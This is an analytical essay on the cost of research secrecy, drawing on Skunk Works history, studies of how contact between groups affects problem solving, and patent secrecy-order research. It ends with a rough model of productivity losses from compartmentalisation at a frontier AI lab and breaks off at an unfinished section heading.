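Johnson wrote down his method as fourteen rules. According to Lockheed Martin's *Kelly's 14 Rules*, the number of people connected with a project must be restricted "in an almost vicious manner", to between 10 and 25 percent of the usual number. The rules call for few reports, though important work "must be recorded thoroughly", and for strict control of outsiders' access. Johnson also wanted one manager with almost complete authority, small project offices at both the contractor and the customer, and daily contact between the two. He thought pay should not depend on how many people someone supervised.

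Nicolai (1997), in *Skunk Works Lessons Learned*, gives Lockheed's reasons for each rule. The program manager should control access by outsiders even if the customer makes no security demands, because doing so is "a cost avoidance measure". Visitors take up time even when they pose no security risk.

None of the fourteen rules limits what members of the team may tell each other. Nicolai writes that individual managers could see all the plans and schedules and understood how their part fitted into the whole. Rich recalls in his 1994 memoir, *Skunk Works*, that designers spent at least a third of their day on the shop floor and that two or three shop workers were usually upstairs in the design room. The specialists in weight, structures and flight testing sat two feet apart. Skunk Works therefore resembled Los Alamos, with strong external secrecy and a good deal of openness inside. Its example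 does not support keeping neighboring teams ignorant of each other's work.

### Three fast aircraft

*Managing Lockheed's Skunk Works*, an essay that quotes both men's memoirs at length, dates the Army's go-ahead for the first project, the XP-80 jet fighter, to June 8, 1943. Johnson had promised the aircraft within 180 days. Lockheed was building about 28 aircraft a day and had almost no room, so he put a circus tent over some crates beside the wind tunnel and brought in 22 engineers he had worked with before. The Army supplied guns, a radio and wheels within six days of approving the project. The team delivered the aircraft on day 143, and it first flew about ten weeks later, on January 8, 1944.

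For the U-2, Johnson offered to build twenty aircraft with spares for roughly $22 million and to have the first one flying within eight months. He chose 24 engineers, and the project staff eventually reached 81. The team completed the first aircraft less than nine months after the contract. Lockheed returned $2 million and built six extra aircraft from unused spare parts, which reduced the average cost per aircraft from $1.1 million to about $770,000.

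The first stealth aircraft were two small test planes code-named Have Blue, which led to the F-117A. The Air Force wanted them in fourteen months. Workers began building the first in July 1976, and it flew in December 1977, a few months late. The project cost $30 million, including two years of tests, and Rich says a prototype of that kind would normally have cost the government three or four times as much. He attributes the saving to the use of existing hardware. The engines came from a Navy order, the pilot's seat from the F-16 fighter and the navigation system from the B-52 bomber. A company could save money this way without secrecy, although in this case the Air Force officer who collected the engines had to ship them by roundabout routes to hide their destination.

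### What security cost on Have Blue

After an outside expert confirmed the radar tests, the Air Force put Have Blue under special access. Johnson, by then retired, told Rich to have the decision reversed or drop the project. He predicted that security would raise costs by 25 percent and leave the team too inefficient to get any work done.

The Air Force required the team to stamp, index and lock away every piece of paper. Nobody could be alone in a room with a blueprint, so when one of two machinists went to the toilet, the other had to lock up the blueprint until he came back. Security staff searched desks at night. They also classified a set of coffee mugs that showed the aircraft's nose, so the flight test crew had to keep the mugs in a safe between breaks. Johnson had earlier left documents unstamped so that none looked interesting, and had made sure sensitive papers stayed in the building.

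Clearances worried Rich most. He had to justify each worker's need to know, and the Air Force could refuse a clearance without giving a reason. A full investigation took about nine months, nearly two thirds of the time the Air Force had allowed for the whole project. Rich protested until it agreed to fully investigate only the technicians who needed to know the aircraft's radar cross section (a measure of how large it appears on radar). The Air Force also gave twenty specialists temporary clearances and waived the process for many veterans of earlier secret projects. The team could start quickly because the government already trusted many of its members, so a new organization with the same rules would have waited longer.

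Later in the memoir, Rich puts the cost of classification for a manufacturer at "up to 25 percent" (quoted in Secrecy & Government Bulletin, *Congress Mistakenly Publishes Intelligence Budget*, 1994). Johnson had warned of the same figure, so Rich may have been repeating him rather than reporting a measurement. A 25 percent increase would make security a fifth of the total cost, twice the upper end of the Joint Security Commission's normal range for unacknowledged programs.

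Have Blue's budget suggests that security added less than 25 percent to the project's cost. Johnson estimated it at $28 million before the Air Force imposed special access, and Rich says this turned out almost exactly right. A 25 percent increase would have brought the bill to $35 million. Johnson may have allowed for some secrecy in his estimate, though, or cheap parts may have hidden the increase. The daily routines alone also seem unlikely to have added 25 percent, since they would have had to take up a fifth of each worker's time, or about an hour and a half of an eight-hour shift.

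### Speed with and without secrecy

Rich disliked the security rules, but one of his customers thought secrecy had saved time. In the memoir, General Larry Welch recalls that only five people at his headquarters, the Air Force's Tactical Air Command, were cleared for the stealth program. Once a month he brought the necessary decisions to William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research, who said yes or no. Welch believed that classification had cut out the bureaucracy, and that this "made a tremendous difference".

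Comparing projects that had either secrecy or small teams, but not both, helps separate their effects. Most of the figures below come from Johnson and Rich, who were not neutral about the value of their methods.

| Project | Secret | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| XP-80 fighter | Yes | 23 engineers and six people from the military | Delivered in 143 days |
| U-2 spy plane | Yes | 81 staff | Ready in under nine months |
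| JetStar business jet | No | 55 engineers | Took eight months |
| Agena launch vehicle before Johnson's changes | Yes | 1,206 people in quality control | Reliability of 13.6 percent |
| Agena after his changes | Yes | 69 people in quality control | Finished in nine months instead of eighteen |
| Sea Shadow stealth ship | Yes | 85 administrators and 50 Navy overseers | Rich regretted taking it on |
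| Cheyenne helicopter | No | 145 Army staff | Canceled by the Army |

The Agena is the most useful case because the product and its secrecy stayed the same while the management changed. Johnson returned responsibility for inspection to the suppliers and cut the drawings from a planned 3,900 to 350. He estimated that this saved at least $50 million. The details are less certain than the table suggests, since Rich remembers twelve failed launches in a row before Johnson arrived, which does not fit a reliability of 13.6 percent. Rich also acknowledges that the successful thirteenth launch may have been a coincidence.

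Sea Shadow shows that secrecy does not keep a project small. Rich handed the ship to Lockheed's Ocean Division because of company politics, along with six of his people under Ugo Coty. The division's administrators soon pushed Coty's group aside. Then the Navy sent its overseers, one of whom asked where the top-secret prototype's paint locker was. The Navy also commissioned a modified JetStar, which took 27 months to complete, while the slightly simpler original took eight. The review of the Navy version's full-size model drew 300 visitors, compared with six for the original.

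The Cheyenne project shows how much the success of Johnson's methods depended on the customer. Johnson had the project's leader and six supervisors follow his operation for six months. Six months after they started applying his methods, their purchasing department was larger than his entire engineering department, which was working on seven projects. Johnson blamed the Army, which had ten test centers and bases involved and nobody in charge of them all. On the U-2 and SR-71, he had dealt with at most six people from the CIA and the Air Force combined.

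Selection explains some of the remaining difference. Nicolai writes that it is not unusual for a small group of designers to turn out three times as many drawings as the average. A team of such people a quarter of the normal size would do 75 percent of the normal team's work, even without Johnson's other rules. This helps the project but not necessarily the company, because other projects lose their best designers. Such selection also becomes harder as a project grows. Have Blue employed at most 340 people directly, while the F-117A needed 2,500 for development and 4,000 for production.

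Secrecy seems to have helped mainly by giving officials a reason to skip the usual procedures, but it can also let a bad project continue. Collier (2026), in *What America Learned About Democracy When It Gained Stealth*, recounts that only eight members of Congress knew about the stealth programs at one stage, and that the B-2's costs had soared by the time the public saw the aircraft in 1988. The government paid $44.7 billion for only 20 aircraft, though the price of each was high partly because the development cost was spread over so few. Rich, who had benefited more than most from skipping those procedures, wrote that the government should not use secrecy to hide mistakes or block oversight, and that it should review every secret program every two years and either declassify or end it.

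Skunk Works also had failures. From 1956 to 1958 Rich helped design the CL-400, a spy plane that burned liquid hydrogen, according to the Online Archive of California's *Ben R. Rich Papers*. A small team quickly solved the hard engineering problem, and the engine system worked in full-scale ground tests. But the aircraft would have flown from secret bases in remote places around the world, and the project ended because supplying them with liquid hydrogen would have cost too much, according to a tribute to Rich published by the National Academies Press.

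### What the closed team took from outside

The idea behind Have Blue came from an openly published Soviet paper. Denys Overholser, a mathematician at Skunk Works, read the paper nine years after it appeared in Moscow. In it, the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev showed how to calculate the radar reflections from the edges of an object. Overholser realized that a computer could divide an aircraft into thousands of flat triangles and add up their reflections. According to Collier, Northrop's own work on applying the theory to aircraft was unclassified, and the Air Force made it available to Lockheed.

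An outsider also rescued the project. Some people at the Pentagon suspected that Lockheed had rigged its radar tests, so Rich invited Lindsay Anderson, a radar expert at MIT, to check them. Anderson brought ball bearings from golf-ball size down to an eighth of an inch across and had the team glue them to the nose of the model. If the model had reflected more than a ball, the radar could not have measured the ball. The radar measured even the smallest ball, and the readings agreed with theory. Rich thought the stealth effort could have ended if Anderson had reported otherwise.

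Rich could choose when to let outsiders in, which made Anderson's visit very different from the presence of the Navy's fifty overseers. A manager with a weaker design might have chosen to keep outsiders out.

### Independent attempts at one problem

Restricting what groups share could also speed research by keeping them from all copying the same idea. Suppose four groups at the battery company each look for a coating that will not crack, and each has a 30 percent chance of finding the best one. If they work separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is 76 percent. If all four adopt the first group's approach after a week, the chance may fall toward 30 percent.

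In *The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise*, Lazer and Friedman simulated a network in which less successful agents copy more successful ones. On a complex problem, a network that spread information quickly did better in the short run but worse in the long run, because its agents settled on a good solution and stopped looking while those in a slow network kept exploring. In *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, Zollman (2007) found a similar tradeoff among simulated scientists. In some settings, the community was more reliable when its members knew less about each other's results, but it took longer to reach the right answer.

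People do more than copy whoever is ahead, so experiments with people are more informative. In *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) gave groups of three a map with 25 cities and asked for the shortest route through all of them. Each person had 17 rounds to improve their route. Members of some groups could see each other's routes in every round, some only in every third round, and some never. In a second set of trials, participants could also reload their own best route with one click.

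| Contact | Groups that found the shortest route | Different routes tried per group | Average route | Found it when people could reload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | 33.3% | 21.4 | Good | 39.1% |
| Every third round | 48.3% | 27.5 | Equally good | 39.3% |
| Never | 44.1% | 30.5 | Worse | 38.1% |

Constant contact improved the average route but made the best routes worse. With occasional contact, groups had a good average and a good chance of finding the shortest route, although their lead over groups with no contact in finding the shortest route was too small to be statistically reliable. Even the person in the lead improved after seeing the others' worse routes, because those routes contained correct stretches that the leader had missed. This only worked when the three had spent some time apart and had come up with different routes.

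The advantage disappeared when people could reload their best route. They then tried between 20 and 29 percent fewer routes, and the three kinds of group found the shortest route about equally often. Researchers normally save their code, notes and best results, so a laboratory would probably gain less from separation than the first set of trials implies. The task is also much simpler than research. A participant could judge a route by its length and start again in the next round, whereas a design team may need months to learn that an approach has failed.

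Boudreau and Lakhani's "'Open' disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse" (2015) reports a larger test on a real problem. The researchers recruited 733 mathematicians, programmers and scientists for a two-week contest to write a program for computational biology. They randomly assigned participants to separate groups and paid prizes by rank within each group. Participants could inspect and reuse the intermediate solutions of others in their group immediately under early disclosure, but only after the contest ended under final disclosure. The prizes totaled $18,000, according to the Innovation Growth Lab, a research organization that collects such trials.

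Early disclosure produced better solutions at lower cost. Performance rose smoothly and entries clustered around the best result, but participants tried fewer approaches. Innovation Growth Lab's *"Open" Disclosure of Innovations, Incentives and Follow-on Reuse*, a summary of the trial, reports that final disclosure attracted more participants, effort and variety, but that much of this effort went into weaker approaches.

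Boudreau and Lakhani caution that the better result under early disclosure may not hold elsewhere. They needed very large groups to imitate a population of inventors, so they had few to compare. The prizes also caused part of the lost effort, since a contestant who reveals a good idea early helps rivals win. Salaried colleagues have less reason to hold back, though researchers who compete for credit or promotion may have some.

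### When less contact helps

Bernstein and colleagues found that constant contact made the best solutions worse, while Boudreau and Lakhani found that early disclosure improved them. Group size may explain part of the difference. When one member of a trio copies another, the group loses a third of its independent attempts, but a large contest can lose many and still have plenty. The kind of work also matters, because contestants could improve one part of someone else's program, whereas changing one part of a route often makes the rest worse. Bernstein and colleagues also note that earlier studies found that well-connected groups did better on simple problems with clear feedback.

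Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015), in *Facts and Figuring*, offer another explanation. They varied who could communicate with whom in groups of sixteen people solving a complex problem. Dense connections led members to gather more diverse information but come up with less diverse theories. More contact therefore helps while a team is collecting facts, but can hurt when it has to explain them.

Less contact is most likely to help when nobody has a workable approach, each group can test its own idea with few resources, and only the best result counts. Based on the contest, the Innovation Growth Lab similarly recommends disclosing solutions early when people already know an effective one, and only at the end when they don't. More contact is better under a tight deadline, because the simulated networks that shared less needed time to overtake the others.

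Compartments rarely create these conditions. In all of these studies, the people kept apart were working on the same problem, but need-to-know usually separates people who work on different parts of a problem, such as Dr. Chen with her data and the training team with its recipe. Chen does not develop an alternative recipe while she waits for a summary of the team's. To gain from independence, a company would have to give two compartments the same task, pay for both, and let them compare results from time to time.

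Lockheed and Northrop came close to this arrangement. Both companies knew Ufimtsev's theory, and they competed on a radar range before the government chose Lockheed's design for Have Blue. Lockheed then built an aircraft of flat panels, and Northrop later built the B-2 as a flying wing. The two aircraft had different missions, so they were not competing solutions to the same problem, but by paying two companies the Air Force got two distinct approaches to stealth.

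## How much secrecy reduces later invention

Denys Overholser could apply Ufimtsev's theory to aircraft because the Soviet Union had let Ufimtsev publish it. If the paper had stayed secret, Lockheed would not have known what it was missing, and no historian could have recorded the loss. Economists have tried to estimate such losses by comparing inventions that a government kept secret with similar ones that inventors could publish.

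Studies of this effect count later inventions mainly through patents. A patent cites earlier patents that resemble it, so an invention that many later patents cite has probably had many successors. In the United States, patent examiners seem to have chosen most of these citations until 1992. A citation therefore shows that two inventions are similar, but does not prove that the later inventor had read the earlier patent.

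### Eleven thousand secret patents

On July 1, 1940, Congress gave the US Patent Office the power to order an inventor to keep an invention secret and to withhold the patent for as long as necessary. An inventor who disclosed the invention could lose the patent rights and, from 1941, go to prison for two years. Inventors could not appeal. The office issued about 11,200 orders during the war, roughly one for every 25 applications, and lifted nearly all those still in force on November 30, 1945. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross 2022, published in *Management Science* in 2023) uses this program to measure how secrecy affects later invention. Gross found 8,475 of the applications under secrecy orders in the archives of three agencies, and 6,353 of them had become patents by 1979. He left out the Manhattan Project's patents, which stayed secret long after the war.

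Secret patents eventually received more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents of the same type and year because reviewers picked out important inventions. Comparing the two groups would therefore wrongly suggest that secrecy encourages invention, so Gross compared secret patents with each other according to how long the secrecy lasted. Secrecy could last five years for an application from the summer of 1940 but only a few months for one from the spring of 1945. On average, an order delayed the grant of a patent by two and a half years for applications from 1940 and by less than three months for those from 1945. If the reviewers were equally selective throughout the war, the importance of the inventions cancels out, and the remaining difference shows the effect of longer secrecy.

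Among inventors and firms without government war research contracts, secret patents from 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely ever to be cited than patents that reviewers had considered and left open. Secret patents from 1945 were 6.4 points more likely to be cited, as one would expect of more important inventions. The gap between the two years is 12.9 points, or about 15 percent of the average chance of a citation, which was 86 percent. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 22 points.

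This result does not hold for secret patents in general. *WWII Policy Kept Patents Secret, Slowed Innovation* (2019), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of an earlier draft, reports the 15 percent figure for all secret patents and a weaker effect for firms with war research contracts. In the later version, Gross found no detectable effect when he included all patents, and none among the contractors alone. Contractors could ask for permission to show a secret invention to people they vouched for, such as military suppliers, and this may have protected them from the loss.

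Secrecy clearly lowered the chance that a patent would receive at least one or two citations, but Gross found no detectable effect on the chance of receiving more. The effect seems to have fallen mainly on inventions that would have led to little later work, while people still built on the most fertile ones. The reduction was concentrated in patents filed three or four years after the secret one, and it faded after that. Gross calls this a missing generation of follow-on invention, rather than a permanent loss of knowledge.

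He checked the citations against a second measure, the new words that entered patent titles during the war, such as "radar", "semiconductor" and "penicillin". He borrowed the idea from Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, who had traced new scientific words in their study of the collapse of international science. Words from secret patents of 1940 appeared in fewer later titles than comparable words, but words from secret patents of 1943 and 1944 appeared in more. The pattern agrees with the citations, but the evidence is thin, because fewer than 100 of the 1,143 new word stems came from secret patents.

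The main weakness of the citation evidence is that the Patent Office began to print references only in February 1947, so the data miss later inventions patented before then, whether they followed a secret patent or an open one. The reviewers' standards may also have changed. They ordered secrecy for about 25 percent of the applications they considered in 1941 and 40 percent in 1945. The increase suggests looser standards, if anything, which would have made the later secret patents less important on average and hidden part of secrecy's effect.

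### What the orders did to firms

Gross also looked at whether firms changed direction after receiving secrecy orders. For each firm with at least one order, he calculated what share of its wartime applications in a technical field the office had made secret, then checked whether the firm applied for any patent in that field in each five-year period before and after the war. He estimates that a firm with half of its applications in that field under orders became 12 to 15 percentage points less likely to patent in it over the next fifteen years, compared with a firm that had almost none.

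The effect was strong among firms with fewer than twenty patents before 1940, but Gross could not detect it among large firms or contractors. Some small firms stopped patenting for a time. They may have moved their research elsewhere and found it expensive to move back, or they may have kept inventing without applying for patents. Gross thinks the second explanation is less likely, because large firms would be better placed to rely on trade secrets, yet their patenting changed less.

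Part of the effect may have nothing to do with secrecy. If the office made a firm's only wartime application secret, that firm's share is 100 percent, a level that firms with fifty applications rarely approach. High shares are therefore probably common among firms that were barely inventing, many of which might have stopped patenting anyway. Gross compares each firm with its own earlier record, but this does not fully solve the problem if the firm was already in decline. The estimate for small firms is already −27 points for 1935 to 1939, before any secrecy orders. This is too imprecise to prove an earlier decline, but it is reason to discount the small-firm figures somewhat.

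The evidence on sales comes from one company, Du Pont, which was the largest American chemical manufacturer and received the most secrecy orders. Gross took 572 new chemical terms from wartime patent titles and looked for them in five editions of Du Pont's product catalog. About 10 percent of the terms from ordinary patents appeared, but almost none of those from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions. By 1949 there was no significant difference. Secrecy seems to have delayed products by a few years, either Du Pont's own or ones it would have bought or licensed. Other companies could have sold substitutes in the meantime, so Du Pont's customers may not have had to wait.

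There is good evidence that the orders also did what the government wanted and let little leak into print. Until 1945, words from the titles of secret patents appeared in other patents and in books no more often than other new words did, and then their use jumped. This is much weaker evidence about spying, because spies' reports would not appear in a library. Klaus Fuchs's reports to Moscow, for example, left no trace in the published record. A company that assumes an intruder is already inside worries mainly about that kind of leak.

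### Secrecy orders since 1951

Congress continued the orders in peacetime through the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which requires annual renewal of each order. *Do patents enable disclosure?* (de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2024) studied 2,121 American patents from 1982 to 2000 that had been under such orders. Unlike Gross, it compared secrecy with ordinary publication and measured what happened while the orders were still in force.

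Inventors can't cite a secret patent, so researchers counted citations to the older patents that the secret ones built on. For example, suppose two antenna patents from 1985 have each received three citations by 1990. That year, one company improves on the first antenna and the government makes the improvement secret, while another company improves on the second and publishes. If the second patent then receives more citations than the first, the published improvement has probably helped other inventors.

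De Rassenfosse and colleagues matched the older patents by technical class, year, whether the owner was American, and number of citations so far. They focused on secrecy orders that lasted more than three years, which left 505 older patents with a secret successor and 1,244 with a public one. The two groups had the same average number of citations when the orders began. During the secrecy period, the patents with a secret successor received an average of 2.33 citations, compared with 3.72 for those with a public one.

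After adjustment for other differences, the estimated loss was 1.35 citations. The reported reduction of 41 percent is that loss divided by the average of the two groups combined. As a share of the comparison group's citations, the loss is about 36 percent, and a statistical model designed for counts gives 29 percent. The gap had not closed five years after publication, when the same two methods gave 45 and 33 percent. Measured by patents with similar text instead of citations, the loss during secrecy was about a quarter.

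Secrecy orders that lasted less than a year provide a check on the method. Patents became public only when the office granted them, which took about two years, so these short orders did not delay disclosure. If the estimated loss came from some peculiarity of military inventions, it should have appeared here too, but there was no detectable loss.

The groups were matched, not drawn at random, and the military chooses inventions for reasons that patent data may not capture. Some of the missing successors may also have existed in secret, either because the government classified them or because their inventors chose not to apply for patents. The researchers tested this by counting only citations from firms that did no research for the Department of Defense. The loss was 72 percent of the average for those firms, compared with 27 percent for defense contractors. Excluding every firm that had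 ever received a secrecy order barely changed the results. Hidden successors therefore probably do not explain most of the loss, though the study cannot show whether it came from the missing patent document or from the inventor's silence at trade fairs and in journals.

Studies of wider access also suggest that secrecy reduces later invention. De Rassenfosse and colleagues cite research that found local patenting rose after regional patent libraries opened in the United States between 1975 and 1997. Patenting rose similarly after 1734, when British law began to require inventors to describe their inventions. Easier access to information that was already public would matter less to modern researchers, who can search patents from their desks.

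### A simulated border

Esposito (2026) used a simulation to study this question in *Global Science Sustains U.S. Innovation*. He followed citations from scientific papers funded by the US National Science Foundation through later papers to the nearest patent, which gave him 360,419 paths, typically three steps and eight years long. American scientists wrote 83 percent of the papers at the start of these paths, and American inventors produced about 62 percent of the patents at the end, but researchers abroad wrote most of the papers in between.

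He then deleted a random share of the citations that cross the US border and rerouted each path along the shortest remaining route to a patent. Deleting half of them reduced the number of paths that ended in an American patent by 11 percent, and deleting all of them reduced it by 16 percent. Deleting a tenth slightly increased the number, because some paths that would have ended abroad ended in the United States instead. The losses were much smaller than the share of citations he deleted because most ideas still had another route to a patent.

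His measure of productivity, the number of these paths for every American paper on them, fell by 9 percent with half the links gone and by 50 percent with all of them gone. Much of the 50 percent drop follows from how he defined the measure. American scientists wrote about 55 percent of the papers on these paths, and without foreign papers they would have to write all of them. That alone would cut the measure by about 45 percent if each path needed as many papers as before.

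Esposito also projected how many of about 100,900 papers that had not yet led to a patent, but probably would, would lead to American ones. With the border fully closed, the number would fall from 61,407 to 39,118, a drop of 36 percent, although he gives it as 39. Work in progress is more exposed to a closure because about half of it is currently abroad.

These figures come from a simulation, not from observing what happened after a real restriction. The simulation exaggerates the loss by treating each citation as a necessary flow of knowledge, though scientists cite plenty of papers they could have done without. It also exaggerates the loss, at least in the long run, by assuming that nobody responds to the barrier by writing the missing paper at home. It understates the loss by assuming that a rerouted path is worth as much as the original.

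### Secrecy that scientists choose

Academic scientists also keep secrets without government orders. They get credit for being first, so they have a reason to hide unfinished work. In the seventeenth century, Galileo used an anagram to announce what he had seen around Saturn, which established his priority without helping his rivals.

Hong and Walsh (2008), in *For Money or Glory?*, compared surveys of American biologists, mathematicians and physicists taken about thirty years apart. Secrecy had increased, particularly in experimental biology. In 1998, only 13 percent of experimental biologists felt safe discussing their current research with everyone who did similar work. Fear that a competitor would publish first explained more of the secrecy than commercial ties did. Industry funding was associated with more secrecy, but collaboration with industry was associated with less.

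Massachusetts General Hospital surveyed more than 1,800 life scientists and more than 1,000 graduate students and postdoctoral fellows in two studies. The surveys found that data withholding affected researchers in several fields, according to *Scientists study scientific secrecy* (2006), a United Press International report. David Blumenthal, who led the larger survey, said withholding made it harder for colleagues to build on each other's work.

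The surveys rely on self-reports, and respondents can describe a colleague who refused to send a cell line but not a discovery that nobody thought of. Scientists may also overrate projects they had to drop or forget the times they refused someone else. The surveys are more useful as evidence that openness is a matter of degree even where no rule requires secrecy.

### The estimates side by side

| Study | Comparison | Result | Main weakness |
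|---|---|---|---|
| Gross, later patents | Long against short secrecy, inventors without war contracts | 12.9 points less likely to receive any citation | No detectable effect across all patents |
| Gross, firms | Half of a firm's applications secret against almost none | 12 to 15 points less likely to patent in the field | Some firms may already have been in decline |
| Gross, products | Terms from secret against ordinary patents in Du Pont catalogs | Almost none listed in 1944 and 1946, against about 10 percent | One company |
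| De Rassenfosse and colleagues | Older patents with a secret against a public successor | 29 to 41 percent fewer citations during secrecy | Matched groups, not random ones |
| Esposito | Citation network with and without half of its cross-border links | 11 percent fewer paths to American patents | Simulation |
| Hong and Walsh | Biologists' answers in 1998 | 13 percent felt safe talking to everyone in their area | Self-reports |

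### What carries over to compartments

In the patent studies, secrecy cut inventors off from people outside their firms, but work inside the firms went on much as before. Gross found that longer secrecy reduced citations from other firms' patents but did not reduce a firm's citations to its own. People who already knew about an invention kept building on it. Compartments would interfere with this internal work.

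Much of the loss in the patent studies also falls on people outside the organization that keeps the secret. An AI company may be pleased if a rival never builds on its training recipe, but it bears the whole loss if its own data team never does.

Excluding even a few dozen colleagues can add a good deal to the loss of later inventions. Suppose 1,000 outside engineers might be interested in a new battery coating, each with a 0.1 percent chance of improving it within a year, and so might 25 colleagues in other compartments, each with a 2 percent chance. Keeping the coating secret from the outsiders would prevent an average of one improvement a year, and keeping it from the colleagues would prevent an average of 0.5 more.

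The results for contractors suggest that secrecy reduces later invention much less when people can ask for access. During the war, contractors who could get permission to share showed no detectable loss, and after 1982 defense contractors lost a much smaller share than other firms. A company that answers access requests quickly might therefore lose much less than the headline estimates imply. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of access, because contractors also had government money and a ready customer, and some probably knew about the secret work through other projects.

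De Rassenfosse and colleagues found that the loss of later invention came mainly from inventors far from the owner of the older patent. Among those close by, the loss was small and statistically undetectable. People nearby often share suppliers, former employers and problems, so they depend less on the published document. The smaller loss among them shows that informal contact helps, but strict compartments forbid conversation, so a company can count on that help only if its rules allow some informal contact.

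A manager who can restore access still needs a reason to do it. During the war, any one of four agencies could impose a secrecy order, but lifting one early required all four to agree and took two to six months. One official described a natural tendency to "play it safe". A company's security officer has a similar incentive, because people will blame the officer for a leak but not for an idea that nobody had. A research manager whose own project is waiting for the information is more likely to restore access.

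Part of the measured loss should not carry over to AI companies. A secrecy order kept inventors from patenting their work as well as from disclosing it, which removed much of the reason to invest in the field. Employees of an AI company keep their salaries whatever compartment they are in, although they may lose some recognition.

The patent estimates still allow a rough calculation with the formula for missed combinations, in which a share *s* of useful pairs lies inside one compartment and an open organization would find a share *f* of the rest. If *f* is 0.7, as before, and compartments prevent 29 to 41 percent of the pairs that would otherwise have met across a boundary, the organization loses about 4 to 6 percent of its useful pairs when *s* is 0.8 and about 8 to 11 percent when *s* is 0.6.

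Using the highest patent estimate instead of the lowest raises the loss by about two fifths, whereas lowering *s* from 0.8 to 0.6 doubles it. A company could therefore improve its forecast more with its own records than with another patent study. It could list who contributed ideas to each of its last fifty improvements and count how many of those people the planned boundaries would have separated from the work.

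## What assuming breach would cost a frontier AI lab

AI companies have not published records of this kind, but the earlier figures for waiting and missed combinations still allow a rough estimate for a frontier lab, one of the few companies that train the most capable AI models. Such a lab depends on computing power, or compute, as well as its researchers' time, and compartments waste some of that compute when two teams unknowingly run the same experiment.

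### The model and two cases

Let *a* be the share of researchers' time lost to waiting for access, *c* the share of useful combinations of ideas that never happen, and *d* the share of experiment compute that goes on repeated work. Then:

effective labor *L* = (1 − *a*) × (1 − *c*)

usable compute *C* = 1 − *d*

research input = *L*^α × *C*^(1 − α)

Effective labor here also includes the loss from missed combinations, even though they use up no working hours. A fully open lab has a research input of 1. The exponent α sets how much labor matters compared with compute. With α at 0.4, losing 1 percent of labor lowers research input by about 0.4 percent, and losing 1 percent of compute lowers it by about 0.6 percent.

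In a mild case, *a* is 5 percent, *c* is 10 percent and *d* is 5 percent. Effective labor is 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855, and usable compute is 0.95. Research input falls 9 percent, to 0.91, which is a loss of roughly one month of work a year. In a severe case, *a* is 20 percent, *c* is 30 percent and *d* is 10 percent. Effective labor falls to 0.56, and research input falls 26 percent, a loss of roughly three months a year.

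| Input | Mild | Severe | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, waiting | 5% | 20% | Assumed. Matches one request a week, half of them blocking, with answers in half a day or two days |
| *c*, missed combinations | 10% | 30% | Assumed. The patent studies of secrecy point to 4 to 11% |
| *d*, repeated experiments | 5% | 10% | Assumed, with no measurement behind it |
| α, weight of labor | 0.4 | 0.4 | Loosely evidenced. One estimate is about a third |

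Missed combinations cause nearly half of the loss in both cases. With *c* at zero, the severe loss would be 14 percent instead of 26. The values of *c* used here are probably too high, because they assume an open lab finds every useful combination. The patent estimates, which account for the combinations an open lab would also miss, give a *c* of at most 6 percent in the mild case and 11 percent in the severe one. Total losses then fall to 7 and 18 percent.

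The value of *d* is a pure guess. Open labs also repeat experiments, sometimes to check a result, so *d* should include only the repeats that a shared record would have prevented. A lab could measure *d* by having one small team compare the settings of experiments from different compartments.

The model leaves out the time experts spend answering other people's requests, the loss of people who leave or never join, and spending on guards, vetting and secure buildings. If security took 5 percent of the budget and the lab bought 5 percent less of everything else, the severe loss would rise from 26 to 29 percent.

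### How much labor matters

A lab's research budget gives an estimate of α, labor's weight, without any experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which models how AI systems could speed up AI research, shows that if a lab spends this budget efficiently, α equals labor's share of it. If the two differed, the lab could make faster progress by moving money between chips and salaries. A lab that misjudges the value of its researchers will have a misleading share, but the share will still reflect what its managers believe.

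Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. Setting α to a third changes the losses only slightly, to 8 percent in the mild case and 23 percent in the severe one. But the estimate covers the cost of producing models, while α concerns only researchers and experiments.

Estimates of how much compute goes to experiments differ widely, even for the same company and year. According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experiments used 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs used the rest. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, rely on a press report that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training. Suppose a lab spends $3 billion on researchers and $10 billion on compute. If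 90 percent of the compute spending goes to experiments, the lab spends $9 billion on them, and α is 0.25. If the press report's ratio holds, it spends $2.5 billion, and α is about 0.55.

The formula also assumes that a lab can partly make up for lost labor with extra compute, and vice versa. It sets the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one replaces the other, at 1. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this elasticity for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 data on how the ratio of compute to staff changed as chips became cheaper relative to salaries. When they used raw compute as the second input, the elasticity was 2.58, so labor and compute replace each other easily. When they instead counted experiments at the scale of the largest models, which became more expensive as those models grew, the elasticity was about zero, so extra researchers are useless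 without more large experiments.

Both results come from only 27 observations, one for each company and year. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and Whitfill and Wu assumed the same ratio of research to training compute for every company in every year. They treat the results with caution, and Cunningham and colleagues, including both of them, call the findings inconclusive.

| Assumption | Mild loss | Severe loss |
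|---|---|---|
| α = 0.25 | 7% | 20% |
| α = 0.4 | 9% | 26% |
| α = 0.55 | 10% | 31% |
| α = 0.7 | 12% | 35% |
| α = 0.4, elasticity of 2.58 | 9% | 24% |
| No substitution, labor and compute in balance | 14.5% | 44% |
| No substitution, far more ideas than chips to test them | 5% | 10% |

If compute can easily substitute for researchers' labor, the estimated loss barely changes. If it can't substitute at all, the loss depends on which of the two the lab is short of. A lab with a long queue of untested ideas can lose many of its researchers' hours without running fewer experiments, so it loses only the compute used to repeat experiments. If labor and compute are in balance, idle researchers leave chips idle, and research input falls by the same proportion as labor.

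A lab can find out which description fits by asking its managers, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest, how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. A manager who expects hardly any more progress from twice the researchers probably has little to fear from *a* and *c*, but should worry about *d*.

### Whether the delay accumulates

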